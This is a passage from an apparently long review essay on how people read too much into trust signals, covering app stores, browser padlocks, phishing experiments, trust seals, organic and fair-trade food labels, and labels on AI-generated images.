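In autumn 2011, researchers surveyed 458 smartphone users in Athens about how they chose apps and protected their phones. *Delegate the smartphone user?* (Mylonas, Kastania and Gritzalis, 2013) concluded that most users trusted the app store and disregarded security when choosing and installing apps. About three quarters believed that installing apps from the store was secure, according to Mylonas's *Security and privacy in the smartphone ecosystem*. These people were less likely than others to pay close attention to security messages during installation. Trusting the store may have made them less careful, or people with little interest in security may tend both to trust stores and to skip messages.

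Many of the users did not know that the store reviewed apps, so their trust may not come from overreading that review. Ophoff and Robinson report, in *Exploring End-User Smartphone Security Awareness within a South African context*, that 54.6 per cent of the Athens sample did not know whether anyone tested the apps. They gave a modified version of the questionnaire to 619 smartphone users in South Africa, of whom 64 per cent did not know whether apps in the official store had been tested for security and 25.7 per cent believed that they had. Yet 85 per cent of the women and 77 per cent of the men trusted the store.

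These figures imply that more than half of the whole sample trusted the store without believing that anyone had tested its apps. Even among the few who thought that nobody tested them, 53 per cent considered the store secure. These people cannot be drawing a broad conclusion from a narrow check, because they do not know of the check or do not believe it happens. They may be relying on the reputation of Apple or Google, or on years of installing apps without noticing any harm. Patients in *Do patients trust the FDA?* (2017) similarly knew little about how the FDA approves generic drugs but believed that the drugs were safe and effective.

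The minority who knew about testing were more likely to trust the store, so the review may still add to people's confidence. Neither survey shows what they thought the testers looked for. A user who believes the store scans apps for known malware has understood at least part of what the review certifies. They would be overreading it if they also believed, for instance, that an app that passed cannot misuse personal data.

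Both surveys are also old, and neither sample represents the general public. Nearly two thirds of the South African respondents were students, whom the researchers reached through social media and a university mailing list. About a quarter used a BlackBerry and some used Symbian phones, neither of which is still sold. Today's users may know more about app review, but these figures don't measure that.

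### How the questions shape the answers

A list of possible answers can make people's readings look broader than they are. Suppose a respondent in the padlock survey thought that "the website is secure" and "the connection to the website is secure" meant the same thing. Ticking both would put that person among the 59 per cent who expected connection security and more, although they had no mistaken belief. A list can also suggest ideas that people didn't already have. Someone who had never connected the padlock with privacy might see "the web site respects my privacy" among the options and decide it sounded right.

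The lists cannot be the whole explanation, because people also produce broad readings without them. Carroll's respondents mentioned viruses and suspicious links unprompted, and the breast cancer patients volunteered that approved drugs help most people. But open questions miss beliefs that people hold and don't happen to mention, and they underrate people who understand something but struggle to put it into words.

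Another problem with true/false questions is that some people tend to agree with any statement they are given. In all six privacy policy surveys, the statement was a broad reading of the label, so anyone who agreed out of habit counted as having misread it. Researchers could check for this by giving half the sample a true statement, such as "a site with a privacy policy may still share my information", and seeing whether the share of correct answers rose. The form of the answer may matter too. The statements in 2003 and 2005 were almost identical, but people in 2003 said whether they agreed that they "know" the site will not share their information, while those in 2005 marked the statement true or false. The share of wrong answers was 12 percentage points higher in 2005. Some of that gap may reflect a real change over the two years, but a cautious person might well decline to say "I know"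 and still guess "true".

Strict scoring lowers the share of people who count as correct. Depending on the rule, the proportion who understand the padlock or the encryption behind it could be:

- 7 per cent, if they must state the right meaning themselves, as in Carroll's survey
- 11 per cent, if they must tick connection security and nothing else
- 70 per cent, if they must tick connection security but may tick other things too

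The last two figures come from the same people answering the same question. The 70 per cent had already ticked connection security, so that figure better estimates how many people would learn nothing new from the words "connection encrypted". The 11 per cent figure better estimates how many have no broader belief to correct. Carroll's 7 per cent is harder to use because she counted "a secure web page" as a wrong answer, and it might be a clumsy description of an encrypted one.

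Sometimes the official answer to a survey question is open to dispute, so a respondent who knows enough to doubt it might be marked wrong. In June 2019, Pew put ten questions about digital topics to 4,272 American adults, as Vision Monday reported. Only 30 per cent gave the official answer that "https://" at the start of a web address means that information sent to and from the site is encrypted. Secplicity, a security website, objected that this is not strictly true, because an HTTPS page can load some content without encryption. In the same quiz, 48 per cent gave the official answer that a privacy policy is a contract between a website and its users about their data. But NextTV's *Pew Survey* pointed to a law journal article that disputes whether such policies are contracts.

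The pharmacists faced a similar difficulty when Herink and colleagues asked whether a drug must have a statistically significant result, a clinically significant result, both or neither to win approval. The right answer was neither, and 83 per cent got it wrong. A pharmacist could easily have made this mistake by thinking of the evidence that approved drugs usually have instead of the minimum that the FDA requires. That is much less worrying than believing that approved drugs have no serious side effects.

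Even a perfect measure of what people believe would not show how often they act on it. In the padlock survey, 89 per cent of respondents had a misconception about the icon, but fewer than half of those who saw it mentioned it when explaining their rating of the shop. Most people cited the shop's appearance or products instead, and one thought that it looked "professional enough to have adequate security". Real shoppers may think about the padlock even less, which is why laboratory studies of phishing observe what people do. Understanding the padlock correctly may also make little difference to whether people trust a shop. Among respondents who mentioned the padlock, 88 per cent of those who misunderstood it agreed that the shop seemed trustworthy, as did 75 per cent of those who knew exactly what it meant.

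## Whether padlocks and seals change what people do

Researchers have tested whether people act on their beliefs about the padlock and similar signals by displaying, removing or faking the signals and recording whether participants accepted a site, typed a password or left. The best-known experiments date from 2006 and 2007, when browsers looked quite different, but two later ones observed people outside the laboratory.

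### Telling real sites from fake ones

In *Why Phishing Works*, Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006) showed 22 university students and staff 19 websites in random order and asked which were genuine. Seven were genuine, and twelve imitated banks and other organisations. Participants knew they were looking for fakes, yet on average they judged only 11.6 sites correctly, compared with the 9.5 expected from guessing.

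Only seven of the 22 participants looked for or noticed the browser's padlock. Five judged sites only by the page's content, and they had the five lowest scores, between 6 and 9. A padlock did not obviously help genuine sites either. Seventeen participants rejected a genuine E*Trade page and eleven rejected a genuine Capital One page, although both pages were encrypted, perhaps because both had a plain design and an unfamiliar address. At least 19 participants accepted each of three genuine login pages that had no encryption. Those three pages displayed a picture of a padlock on the page itself, and some participants gave such pictures more weight than the browser's own padlock.

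Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson (2015), in *Why phishing still works*, set 21 people a similar task with 24 sites and an eye tracker. Participants caught 53 per cent of the fakes and spent very little time looking at security signs. Those who looked longer at the browser's own controls, which include the web address, caught more fakes. The address probably helped them rather than the padlock, because the researchers had given several of the fakes certificates and therefore padlocks.

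Participants also saw the genuine LinkedIn site twice, once with encryption and once without. Nineteen accepted the encrypted version and 17 accepted the unencrypted one, so the padlock may have changed two people's decisions or had no effect.

Internet Explorer 7 turned the address bar green on sites with an extended validation certificate, which also identifies the organisation behind the site. In *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007) tested whether this helped people tell genuine sites from fake ones. Their 27 participants first used the real PayPal and Bank of the West sites, then classified 12 pages as genuine or fake. The researchers randomly assigned them to never see the green bar, to see it without explanation, or to see it and read an extract from the browser's help file.

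The green bar had no detectable effect on people who saw it without explanation, and none of them reported using its colour. Some of the fake pages contained a drawing of a whole browser window, with an address bar and a padlock, and participants accepted these pages 63 per cent of the time.

Reading the help file seems to have made people more trusting. Readers were more likely than the other groups to accept a genuine PayPal page that looked suspicious, and more likely than the group without the green bar to accept the fake windows. The extract also described the browser's phishing warnings. Several readers overread this and expected a warning on every fake page, though the filter catches many phishing sites but not all. When no warning appeared, they took the page to be genuine and disregarded the missing green bar. Each group had about nine people and the p-values were between 0.03 and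 0.05, so the differences could be due to chance, though the readers' own explanations make that less likely.

### Logging in to a real bank account

The participants in these experiments had little of their own to lose. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor’s New Security Indicators*, recruited 67 customers of one bank from the area around Harvard University and asked 28 to log in to their own accounts. The other 39 used test accounts and played a doctor who was a customer of the bank. The researchers told 20 of these role-players that the doctor was concerned about keeping the password safe.

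Each participant did five small tasks on the bank's website, such as looking up the date of the last statement. During the third task, software on the laptop removed the padlock and the "https" from the browser. All 63 participants whose actions the researchers could verify then entered their passwords, including 27 who were using their own accounts. When asked about any difficulties with the task, nobody mentioned the missing padlock or "https".

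In the fourth task, the software also removed a picture that each customer had chosen in advance. The bank normally displayed this picture above the password box to show that the page was genuine, and had repeatedly told customers not to log in without it. The page now had a notice attributing the picture's absence to an upgrade. Of the 25 participants using their own accounts, 23 still logged in. In the fifth task, participants saw a full-page warning advising them to close the site, and 8 of the 22 using their own accounts continued anyway.

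Fourteen of those 22 participants refused to log in once they had seen the warning, so most of them were willing to stop if they noticed something alarming. That makes it less likely that they had typed their passwords without a padlock simply because a university was paying them $25 and they wanted to finish. But the warning always came last, and the two earlier clues may have made people more suspicious by then.

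The first result rules out the possibility that a large share of such customers would refuse to log in without a padlock, but a small share still might. If 13 per cent of such customers would refuse, a random sample of 27 would still contain none of them about one time in 40. The experiment may also have missed some of the most careful people, since three volunteers refused to sign the consent form because they were worried about revealing their banking data.

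One participant clearly overread a signal. He said he ignored the warning because he then saw the right picture above the password box. Banks had encouraged this inference. ING Direct told customers that when their picture appeared, "you’ll know immediately that it’s safe to enter your Login PIN". But an attacker could get a customer's picture from the bank and display it on a fake page.

### Experiments outside the laboratory

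Schechter and colleagues removed the padlock from a real bank's site, but overreading a padlock is more dangerous when it appears on a fake page. *The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy* (Ma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment from March 2018 in which researchers sent a phishing email to 266 members of a university's IT staff. The email warned that someone might have broken into the recipient's device, and it linked to a copy of the university's login page. The researchers randomly assigned each recipient either an encrypted link and page or unencrypted ones.

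Among people who opened the email, 72 per cent followed the link when it was encrypted and 60 per cent when it was not. On the encrypted version of the page, 32 of 47 people (68 per cent) entered a password, compared with 25 of 45 (56 per cent) on the unencrypted version. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.17 and p = 0.31), and Ma and colleagues call their results "merely suggestive". In their review of earlier work, von Zezschwitz and colleagues report that more people clicked and entered passwords when the HTTPS signs appeared, but do not mention that this could be due to chance.

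The difference in clicks almost disappears if we count all 247 recipients in the final analysis, whether or not they were recorded as opening the email. Of those sent an encrypted link, 38 per cent visited the page, as did 37 per cent of the others. The researchers recorded an email as opened only if the recipient's software loaded a logo, and they recorded fewer openings in the encrypted group (52 per cent, against 61 per cent). The kind of link probably didn't affect this, since people had to open the email to see the link.

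Among all recipients, 26 per cent entered a password with the padlock and 20 per cent without it. The padlock may have reassured people once they reached the page, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap among recipients runs from about −5 to +16 percentage points. If the true rates among visitors were 68 and 56 per cent, researchers would need about 240 visitors to each version for a good chance of detecting the difference, and Ma and colleagues had fewer than 50.

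*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) had a far larger sample, because the researchers worked at Google and could experiment on Chrome. At the time, Chrome displayed the owner's legal name beside the padlock on sites with an extended validation certificate. For two weeks in January 2019, the researchers hid the name but kept the padlock for a random 1 per cent of users, and compared them with another 1 per cent who saw both. Each group contained millions of users.

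Hiding the name had almost no effect. Users submitted 43.45 forms per 100 page visits when they could see it and 43.49 when they could not. They also left pages, downloaded files and let Chrome fill in their card details at about the same rates. The confidence interval for forms excludes a fall of more than 0.3 per 100 visits, so at most about one submission in 145 depended on the name.

Users who could see the name did open the site information panel more often, on 0.25 per cent of visits compared with 0.02 per cent for the others, but they were much less likely to do anything once it was open. Thompson and colleagues suggest that people either clicked the large label by accident or were curious about it.

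This is strong evidence that the company name had little effect, but we can't judge the padlock's effect from it because both groups saw the padlock. The sites were also genuine and had their usual addresses, so a missing name might still help someone already suspicious of an odd address.

The same researchers surveyed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain about a login page for PayPal or HSBC. The company name beside the address had the correct country code, a wrong one such as Russia's, or no code. At most 8 per cent of respondents in any group noticed something odd about the code, and the groups felt about equally comfortable logging in. Between 16 and 35 per cent of each group gave the padlock or another sign of HTTPS as a reason for feeling comfortable, while no more than 2 per cent gave the company name, even though it certifies more.

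### Seals

There is less behavioural evidence on trust seals. The most successful fake site in Dhamija and colleagues' experiment fooled 20 of the 22 participants. It copied the Bank of the West home page, used an address with two v's in place of the w, and displayed a seal from Verisign, a company that issued certificates. Six participants clicked the seal, which opened a genuine Verisign page confirming the real bank's certificate. They could have discovered the trick only by comparing the address on that page with the address of the site they were visiting.

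These six were unusually careful because they tried to verify the seal. Verisign's page was accurate but described another website. Any site could link to it, so the seal proved nothing about the page displaying it.

People do not trust every seal. Alsharnouby and colleagues put a "Verified by Visa" logo on a page that asked for credit card details, supposedly to check whether they had been stolen. Twenty of the 21 participants rejected the page. They may have found the request too suspicious for any logo to persuade them. Nobody saw the page without the logo, so we cannot tell whether it made the page any more convincing.

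Whether people recognize a seal may matter more than what it certifies. *Deceit and Deception*, a large study of phishing, describes earlier interviews in which most participants said "Verisign secured" increased their trust, but none expressed more confidence because of seals from TRUSTe or BBBOnline. All three seals came from outside companies, so participants weren't simply trusting any outside endorsement.

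What people say in interviews may differ from what they buy. *The Value of Third-Party Assurance Seals in Online Retailing* (Özpolat and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment that measured completed purchases. Retailers can use such data to estimate what a seal is worth, but the data don't show whether shoppers overread it. Even if seals increased purchases most at small shops and among first-time customers, this could be because shoppers who know nothing about a shop read too much into its seal, or because they have the best reason to use any evidence they can get.

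### Do people ignore the padlock or overread it?

Most people in surveys read too much into the padlock, but nobody in the bank experiment seemed to care when it was missing. Both results could be right if most people ignore the padlock while a minority looks for it and trusts it too much.

There is good evidence that a minority of people pay attention to the padlock, at least when researchers ask them to judge a page. About a third of Dhamija and colleagues' participants noticed it. In von Zezschwitz and colleagues' survey, 44 per cent of those who saw it mentioned it. Together with the 16 to 35 per cent in the login survey, these figures suggest that between a sixth and nearly a half of people use the padlock when they assess a site. The proportion depends heavily on the instructions. In an earlier eye-tracking study by Whalen and Inkpen, which Alsharnouby and colleagues describe, two thirds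 of participants looked at the lock after the researchers prompted them to think about security.

It is less clear that this minority overreads the padlock, because none of these experiments measured both what people believed about it and whether they relied on it when logging in. If the 89 per cent rate of misconceptions in von Zezschwitz and colleagues' survey also held among those who mentioned the padlock, about 39 per cent of the people who saw it both used it and misread it. Dhamija and colleagues' interviews suggest a lower figure. Half of their participants connected the padlock with protecting data sent to or from the site, which is roughly right, though some may have believed it meant more.

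It is therefore reasonable to guess that a third of people use the padlock and overread it when asked to assess a page. Among people doing tasks on their own bank's website, probably fewer than 13 per cent would act on the padlock at all, and fewer still would act on a misreading of it.

But the attentive minority may not be a fixed group. The same person could ignore the padlock at a familiar bank and rely on it at an unfamiliar shop. A padlock can't increase logins if everyone would log in anyway, so it should make the most difference when people are unsure whether to go ahead.

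Renkema-Padmos and Baum (2014), in *Through the Frosted Glass*, showed people a screenshot of the genuine Gmail login page and asked whether the website was secure. After correcting for careless answers, they estimated that 71 per cent said yes. In a short follow-up survey, they erased the padlock from the screenshot, and 48 per cent said yes. The table compares this result with the others, starting with the case in which people were most willing to go ahead without a padlock.

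| Experiment | Decision | With padlock | Without padlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schechter and colleagues | Enter a password at a familiar bank | 100% | 100% |
| Alsharnouby and colleagues | Accept the LinkedIn site as genuine | 90% | 81% |
| Ma and colleagues | Enter a password on a phishing page | 68% | 56% |
| von Zezschwitz and colleagues | Continue with an order at an unfamiliar shop | 74% | 50% |
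| Renkema-Padmos and Baum | Call the Gmail login page secure | 71% | 48% |

The padlock made no difference at the familiar bank but a difference of more than 20 percentage points in the last two rows, where about half of people would have gone ahead without it. This fits the idea that the padlock matters most to people in doubt. However, the two largest differences could also arise because they come from surveys, which prompt people to think about security and in which they face no consequences if they are wrong. The differences in the second and third rows could also be due to chance. A better test would remove the padlock from a familiar bank and an unfamiliar shop in the same experiment.

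The answer affects where we should expect overreading to do harm. Phishing pages usually imitate organisations that their victims already trust, so the padlock may add little. A fraudulent shop with an invented name has no established reputation, so customers may rely more on its padlock or seal, although none of these experiments tested such a shop.

### Role-play, low stakes and old browsers

Schechter and colleagues designed their experiment partly to test whether role-play makes people careless, and it seems to. When the full-page warning appeared, 22 of the 35 role-players (63 per cent) entered the password, compared with 8 of the 22 people using their own accounts (36 per cent). Across all three clues, the role-players behaved significantly less securely (p = 0.037). Telling role-players that the doctor was concerned about the password did not make them more careful.

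Experiments with borrowed accounts therefore probably exaggerate how reckless people are. Experiments that ask participants to find fakes exaggerate how careful they are, because few people visit their bank's website looking for signs that it is fake. These biases cannot easily explain why so few people used the padlock, since few did so even when they were looking for fakes or risking their own passwords.

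Even the people who used their own accounts may have felt safer than they would at home, because they were in a university building and the consent form promised that the researchers would not record sensitive information. The recipients of the phishing email did not know about the experiment, so they did not have this reason to feel safe. But they worked in IT, and may have understood HTTPS better than most people.

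The age of the studies matters more for some findings than for others. In 2006, it was often sensible to ignore a missing padlock, because genuine companies put login forms on unencrypted pages. Three of the seven genuine sites in Dhamija and colleagues' experiment did this. The padlock was also easy to miss in Internet Explorer 6, which the bank customers used, because it appeared in the bottom right corner of the window.

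By 2019, Ma and colleagues note, Chrome had begun to flag unencrypted pages as a problem instead of merely omitting a sign of security. If researchers repeated the bank experiment in a browser that labels these pages insecure, more customers would probably stop. That would be evidence about warnings, and a phisher can avoid this one by getting a certificate.

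## Experiments on judgements that go beyond what a mark certifies

Experiments with food labels isolate overreading better than studies of logins and purchases do, because researchers can ask directly about something the label does not cover. Several have tested whether an organic label changes how many calories people think a food contains.

### Organic biscuits

In 2010, the psychologists Schuldt and Schwarz showed 114 students at the University of Michigan the nutrition panel for Oreo cookies. For 72 students, chosen at random, the text described the cookies as "made with organic flour and sugar". Both panels gave 160 calories for two cookies, and the instructions drew attention to this number. The students rated the cookies against other brands on a scale from 1 (fewer calories) to 7 (more calories). The organic cookies averaged 3.94 and the ordinary ones 5.17. According to the University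 of Michigan's *Organic food misperceptions can sabotage diet and weight-loss*, 38 per cent of students thought the organic cookies had fewer calories than competing brands, and 12 per cent thought this of the ordinary cookies.

Schwarz's explanation is that students who saw 160 calories on an organic cookie presumed that conventional cookies had more. They cannot have been sensibly guessing at a missing fact, since the panel gave the calorie count. But on average they rated the organic cookies almost exactly at the middle of the scale. The label mostly moved students from thinking that Oreos were more fattening than other cookies to thinking that they were about the same, and most did not call the organic ones low in calories.

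The label had a larger effect on students with stronger environmental attitudes, though this result was only just statistically significant. Sex, body mass index, politics and the importance students placed on healthy eating made no clear difference.

In a second experiment, 214 students read about Susie, who wanted to lose weight and was thinking of skipping her evening run. They were slightly more willing to excuse her when she had chosen an organic dessert than when she had chosen an ordinary one (5.42 against 4.99 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.05). They were about as willing to excuse her when she had eaten no dessert (5.37) as when she had chosen the organic one. Schuldt and Schwarz suggest that eating organic food may have seemed virtuous enough to earn her some leniency. That idea needs stronger support, because the result is borderline significant and a related finding has failed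 to replicate. Eskine (2012), in *Wholesome Foods and Wholesome Morals?*, linked exposure to organic food to changes in moral judgement, but Moery and Calin-Jageman found almost no effect when they repeated the work with 377 people.

The calorie result has held up better. *The calories underestimation of “organic” food* (Besson, Lalot and colleagues, 2019) repeated the cookie experiment twice. The table gives the average calorie ratings and the gap between them in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual answers vary.

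| Experiment | Participants | Organic | Ordinary | Gap | Should people eat the organic cookies more often? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuldt and Schwarz (2010) | 114 students | 3.94 | 5.17 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Besson and colleagues (2019), students | 151 students | 2.90 | 3.81 | 0.92 | No difference |
| Besson and colleagues (2019), public | 269 adults | 4.47 | 4.96 | 0.35 | Yes |

The effect was just over a third as large among adults from the general public as among students. The order of the tasks may explain some of the difference. Before judging the cookies, the students had sorted words such as "natural" and pictures of high- and low-calorie foods into categories, which may have led them to connect the two. The adults did a similar task after judging the cookies, so their result is probably the better guide to the label's own effect. They were also not willing to pay more for the organic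 cookies (€1.01 a batch, against €1.07 for the other cookies).

Besson and colleagues used the sorting tasks to measure how closely each person associated "organic" with "good" and with "low-calorie". Neither association predicted how strongly the label affected that person's calorie rating. This counts against the simplest version of the halo explanation, in which people who feel warmest about organic food should make the largest error.

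Cookies may also be a favourable case. Besson, Durand and Zerhouni (2025), in *The Organic Halo Effect*, had 198 French adults rate ten high-calorie dishes, such as four-cheese pizza, and ten low-calorie ones, such as tomato soup. Each participant saw all the dishes as organic or all as conventional, with the calories displayed. Averaged over the 20 dishes, the label had no detectable effect. It lowered the ratings of the high-calorie dishes and seemed to raise those of the low-calorie ones. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that chance could easily explain the rise but is less likely to explain the fall (p ≈ 0.04).

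People who often read nutrition information responded to the label more, although the researchers had registered a prediction that they would be harder to mislead. Participants also recommended eating the conventional low-calorie dishes more often than the organic ones, perhaps because organic food costs more. The organic label led people to recommend eating a food more often in two of the four experiments, made no difference in one and had the opposite effect in one. Its effect on calorie judgements is more consistent, at least for rich food.

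### Fair wages and other good deeds

People might connect organic farming with calories because both relate to health. Farmers' pay does not, so it provides a harder test. *The “Fair Trade” Effect* (Schuldt, Muller and Schwarz, 2012) reports that participants judged chocolate to have fewer calories when they read that it was fair trade. Some of these participants read that a fictional company paid cocoa farmers 50 per cent more than the market price, according to the University of Michigan's *Consumers mistake fair-trade foods for lower-calorie*.

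A further experiment used a description of how the company treated its workers instead of a fair trade claim. At least some participants thought the chocolate had fewer calories if the company provided excellent wages and health care than if it provided poor wages and no health care. A good impression of a company may therefore be enough to lower calorie estimates, even without a mark. But we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap arose because bad employers made the chocolate seem more fattening.

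Besson, Durand and Zerhouni cite an earlier study that found an effect in the other direction: people thought an energy bar had more calories when it was labelled fair trade. This makes sense if the label creates a general good impression, because people buy energy bars for the energy. It would be hard to explain if people had simply learned that ethical food is low in calories.

Some inferences of this kind may be correct. In *Say cheese!* (2022), information about a dairy company's environmental practices changed people's beliefs about how it treated animals. A dairy that is careful about pollution may well also treat its cows well.

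### Health claims

A health claim can also mislead people by making them stop looking for information. *The impact of health claims on consumer search and product evaluation outcomes* (Roe, Levy and Derby, 1999) analysed an FDA experiment in which interviewers showed food packages to shoppers in malls. When a package carried a health or nutrient claim, shoppers were more likely to look only at the front. Those who looked only at the front, or who read the claim, judged the product more favourably and gave more weight to the claim than to the nutrition panel. Shoppers chose whether to turn the package over, so some of the difference in their judgements may reflect existing differences between those who did and those who didn't.

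Roe and colleagues also distinguish two broader errors. In the first, a halo effect, shoppers who saw a claim on the package rated the product higher on health attributes that the claim did not mention. In the second, which the researchers call a "magic-bullet" effect, shoppers credited the product with health benefits it could not provide. The second error appeared for only one of the three products, which suggests that it depends heavily on the food or the claim.

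More recent experiments show roughly how large such errors are. Companies selling dietary supplements in the United States may write "Supports Heart Health" on a bottle, but by law the phrase must not imply that the product prevents disease. EMJ's *Supplement Labels Overstate Heart Health Benefits* describes a survey in which 2,239 people saw different labels for fish oil. Among those who saw the heart phrase, 62.5 per cent believed that fish oil prevented heart attacks, compared with 53.9 per cent of the others. Most people evidently believed this already, and the label added less than nine percentage points.

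The difference was about twice as large for a supplement called Viadin H, probably because people had fewer existing opinions about it. About 40 per cent of those who saw a claim about the heart thought the supplement reduced the risk of heart attacks, as did 20 to 23 per cent of those who saw a claim about the brain. The brain claim may have contributed to that lower figure despite being irrelevant to heart attacks, but testing this would require a bottle with no claim.

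Other claims have had little effect. *The Impact of Nutrition and Health Claims on Consumer Perceptions* reports a nationally representative survey of 1,039 adults in Ireland, who saw claims such as "Low in fat" on cereal, soup, lasagne and yoghurt. The claims changed how filling some of the foods seemed but had little influence on how healthy or tasty people expected them to be, or on the portion they chose. Familiarity with such foods and belief in the claims predicted people's answers more consistently. The survey was larger than most halo experiments, and its results give reason to doubt that every positive claim produces a halo.

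A modest halo may be justified. Foods with health claims tend to be marginally healthier than similar foods without them, according to *Do Health Claims and Front-of-Pack Labels Lead to a Positivity Bias* (2016), although the claims also often appear on unhealthy products. The cookie experiment rules out this justification because both panels gave the same calories, but most experiments on general healthiness do not rule it out.

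### From rating scales to shopping

These experiments show that a label can change a belief about something it does not certify, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in shops. A participant who has just read about farmers' wages and is then asked about calories may assume that the researchers mentioned the wages for a reason. A shopper has no such prompt, and may never wonder how a chocolate bar compares with other brands. The FTC similarly warned that the fictitious products and plain layout in its own test of food advertisements may have affected how people interpreted the advertisements.

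Laboratory experiments could also understate the problem. Schuldt and Schwarz showed every participant the calorie count, whereas the shoppers in Roe and colleagues' experiment often didn't turn the package over. Someone who sees only the word "organic" has no calorie count to correct a wrong impression.

Studies of actual choices suggest small effects in physical shops. *A meta-analysis of the real-world impact of sustainability labeling on consumer choices* covers 49 studies and 150,221 participants. Labels shifted behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations online but only 0.07 offline, before correction for publication bias (journals' preference for positive results). Overreading probably accounts for only part of that shift, because some of it must come from people who understood the label and wanted a more sustainable product.

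Even less is known about harm. Participants in the cookie experiments didn't eat any cookies, and the supplement surveys measured beliefs, not purchases, as the website Refractor notes. The experiments also recorded people's judgements within minutes of showing them a label. Someone who buys organic biscuits every week might eventually notice the calorie count or become more attached to the first impression. *Measurement and Modeling of Sustainable Food Choice and Purchasing Behavior*, a 2026 review, describes the halo effect as the most robustly documented bias in research on eco-labels, yet finds that the articles it covers mostly discuss the effect without manipulating it experimentally.

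### Spillover to items without a label

A label can also change how people judge items that don't have one. Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand (2020) attached fact-checkers' warnings to some false news headlines and found that this made headlines without warnings seem more accurate. They called this the implied truth effect. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan report in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026) that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings reduced belief in the marked headlines by about 0.032 and raised belief in the unmarked ones by 0.011. In a second experiment, more prominent warnings increased both effects, and the rise in belief was still about a third as large as the fall.

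Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI-generated images. In April 2025, they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 mock posts, mostly about politics. Six contained images made or altered with AI, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring, and six contained authentic news photographs. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw a label on three randomly chosen AI images, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. After each post, participants rated whether the event in the image had really happened.

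The labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" each lowered belief in the marked images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations. The wording made no detectable difference, although the first label describes only how an image was made and the second warns that it may deceive. Belief in the unlabelled images rose by 0.019 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031), about a fifth of the size of the drop for labelled images.

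This rise is not necessarily a mistake. It was 0.024 for authentic photographs, where it brought people closer to the truth, and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, which is small enough to be due to chance. The experiment was too small to tell whether the two figures really differ. It therefore did not establish that labels make people more likely to believe unlabelled AI images, which would have been its most worrying result.

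Some reassurance was also logical, because half of the 12 posts contained AI images but only three of the nine unlabelled posts did. A participant who knew these proportions should have lowered their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled post contained an AI image from 50 to 33 per cent. Participants did not know them, and their beliefs moved by only about two points on a 100-point scale. On average, they seem, if anything, to have inferred too little from a missing label. The participants were also young (31 on average) and unusually skilled with the internet, so the result may not apply to older users.

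People can also misread AI labels as statements about truth. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) describes a study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues that varied both whether a claim was true and whether its illustration came from AI. Labels on the AI images made people more sceptical of true claims that used them, and more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. A real photograph beside a false claim does not make the claim any truer, so this is a clearer case of overreading than the German result.

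### When only some items have been checked

A missing mark is ambiguous whenever the issuer has checked only some of the items. If people see warnings on some headlines, they may assume that a fact-checker examined the others and found nothing wrong. If the mark is positive, they may assume that unmarked items failed the check, as when a shopper thinks an unmarked carton of milk failed an organic inspection that the farm never applied for. The same ambiguity would arise if only some AI systems carried a safety label.

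A simple calculation shows how much coverage matters for warnings. Let c be the share of fake images that carry a label, d the fall in belief when a fake is labelled and r the rise in belief when it is not. Labelling reduces average belief in fakes only if

c × d > (1 − c) × r, which means c > r / (r + d)

With the German estimates (d = 0.091 and r = 0.019), labels must cover at least 17 per cent of fakes to do more good than harm on this measure. With the figures from Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, they must cover about 26 per cent of false headlines.

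Actual coverage may not be far above these levels. LeeYouk and Karahalios cite an audit in which Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled only 33 per cent of the deepfakes that experts identified. Even when the auditors uploaded AI content with standard signals of its origin, the platforms labelled only 61 per cent of it. The German estimates imply that, at 33 per cent coverage, labels would still reduce average belief in fakes, but spillover would cancel about two fifths of the benefit.

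The calculation assumes that r stays the same as coverage changes. But people probably find a missing label more reassuring if they think the platform catches most fakes, so a platform that exaggerates its coverage could make the spillover worse. The average also treats all fakes alike, although people who set out to deceive will try hardest to avoid a label, and their images may do more damage than the ones that platforms catch.

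Pennycook and colleagues found that the implied truth effect disappeared when they added "Verified" labels alongside the warnings, presumably because readers could then see that nobody had checked the headlines with neither label. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label for images in the same way. The label would need a reliable check behind it, since people posting fakes would have the most to gain from obtaining it.

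## Whether sealed sites and approved apps are in fact safer

Reading too much into a seal does little harm if the sites that carry it are safe. Researchers have checked whether sites are safer when they carry any of two privacy seals, ten security seals or the padlock. Only one of these, a privacy seal with strict entry rules, had a good record, and so few sites carried it that the result is uncertain.

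### Two privacy seals

Edelman asked whether sites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe or its rival BBBOnline behaved better than other sites. He checked roughly half a million of the most popular websites, as ranked by a large American internet provider, against the two companies' member lists. His data on the sites' behaviour came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically, typed a new email address into each form it found and counted the messages that arrived. The software also took the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

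| Sites | Passed | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline's privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were 2.2 times as likely to fail as sites without it. But nearly 95 per cent of the sealed sites passed, and the 50 that failed were only 27 more than expected at the ordinary failure rate. A visitor who assumed that a sealed site was decent was usually right, but the seal didn't make that more likely. TRUSTe had certified about 0.38 per cent of the sites that failed and only 0.17 per cent of those that passed, so by Bayes' rule the seal should not have raised a visitor's confidence in a site.

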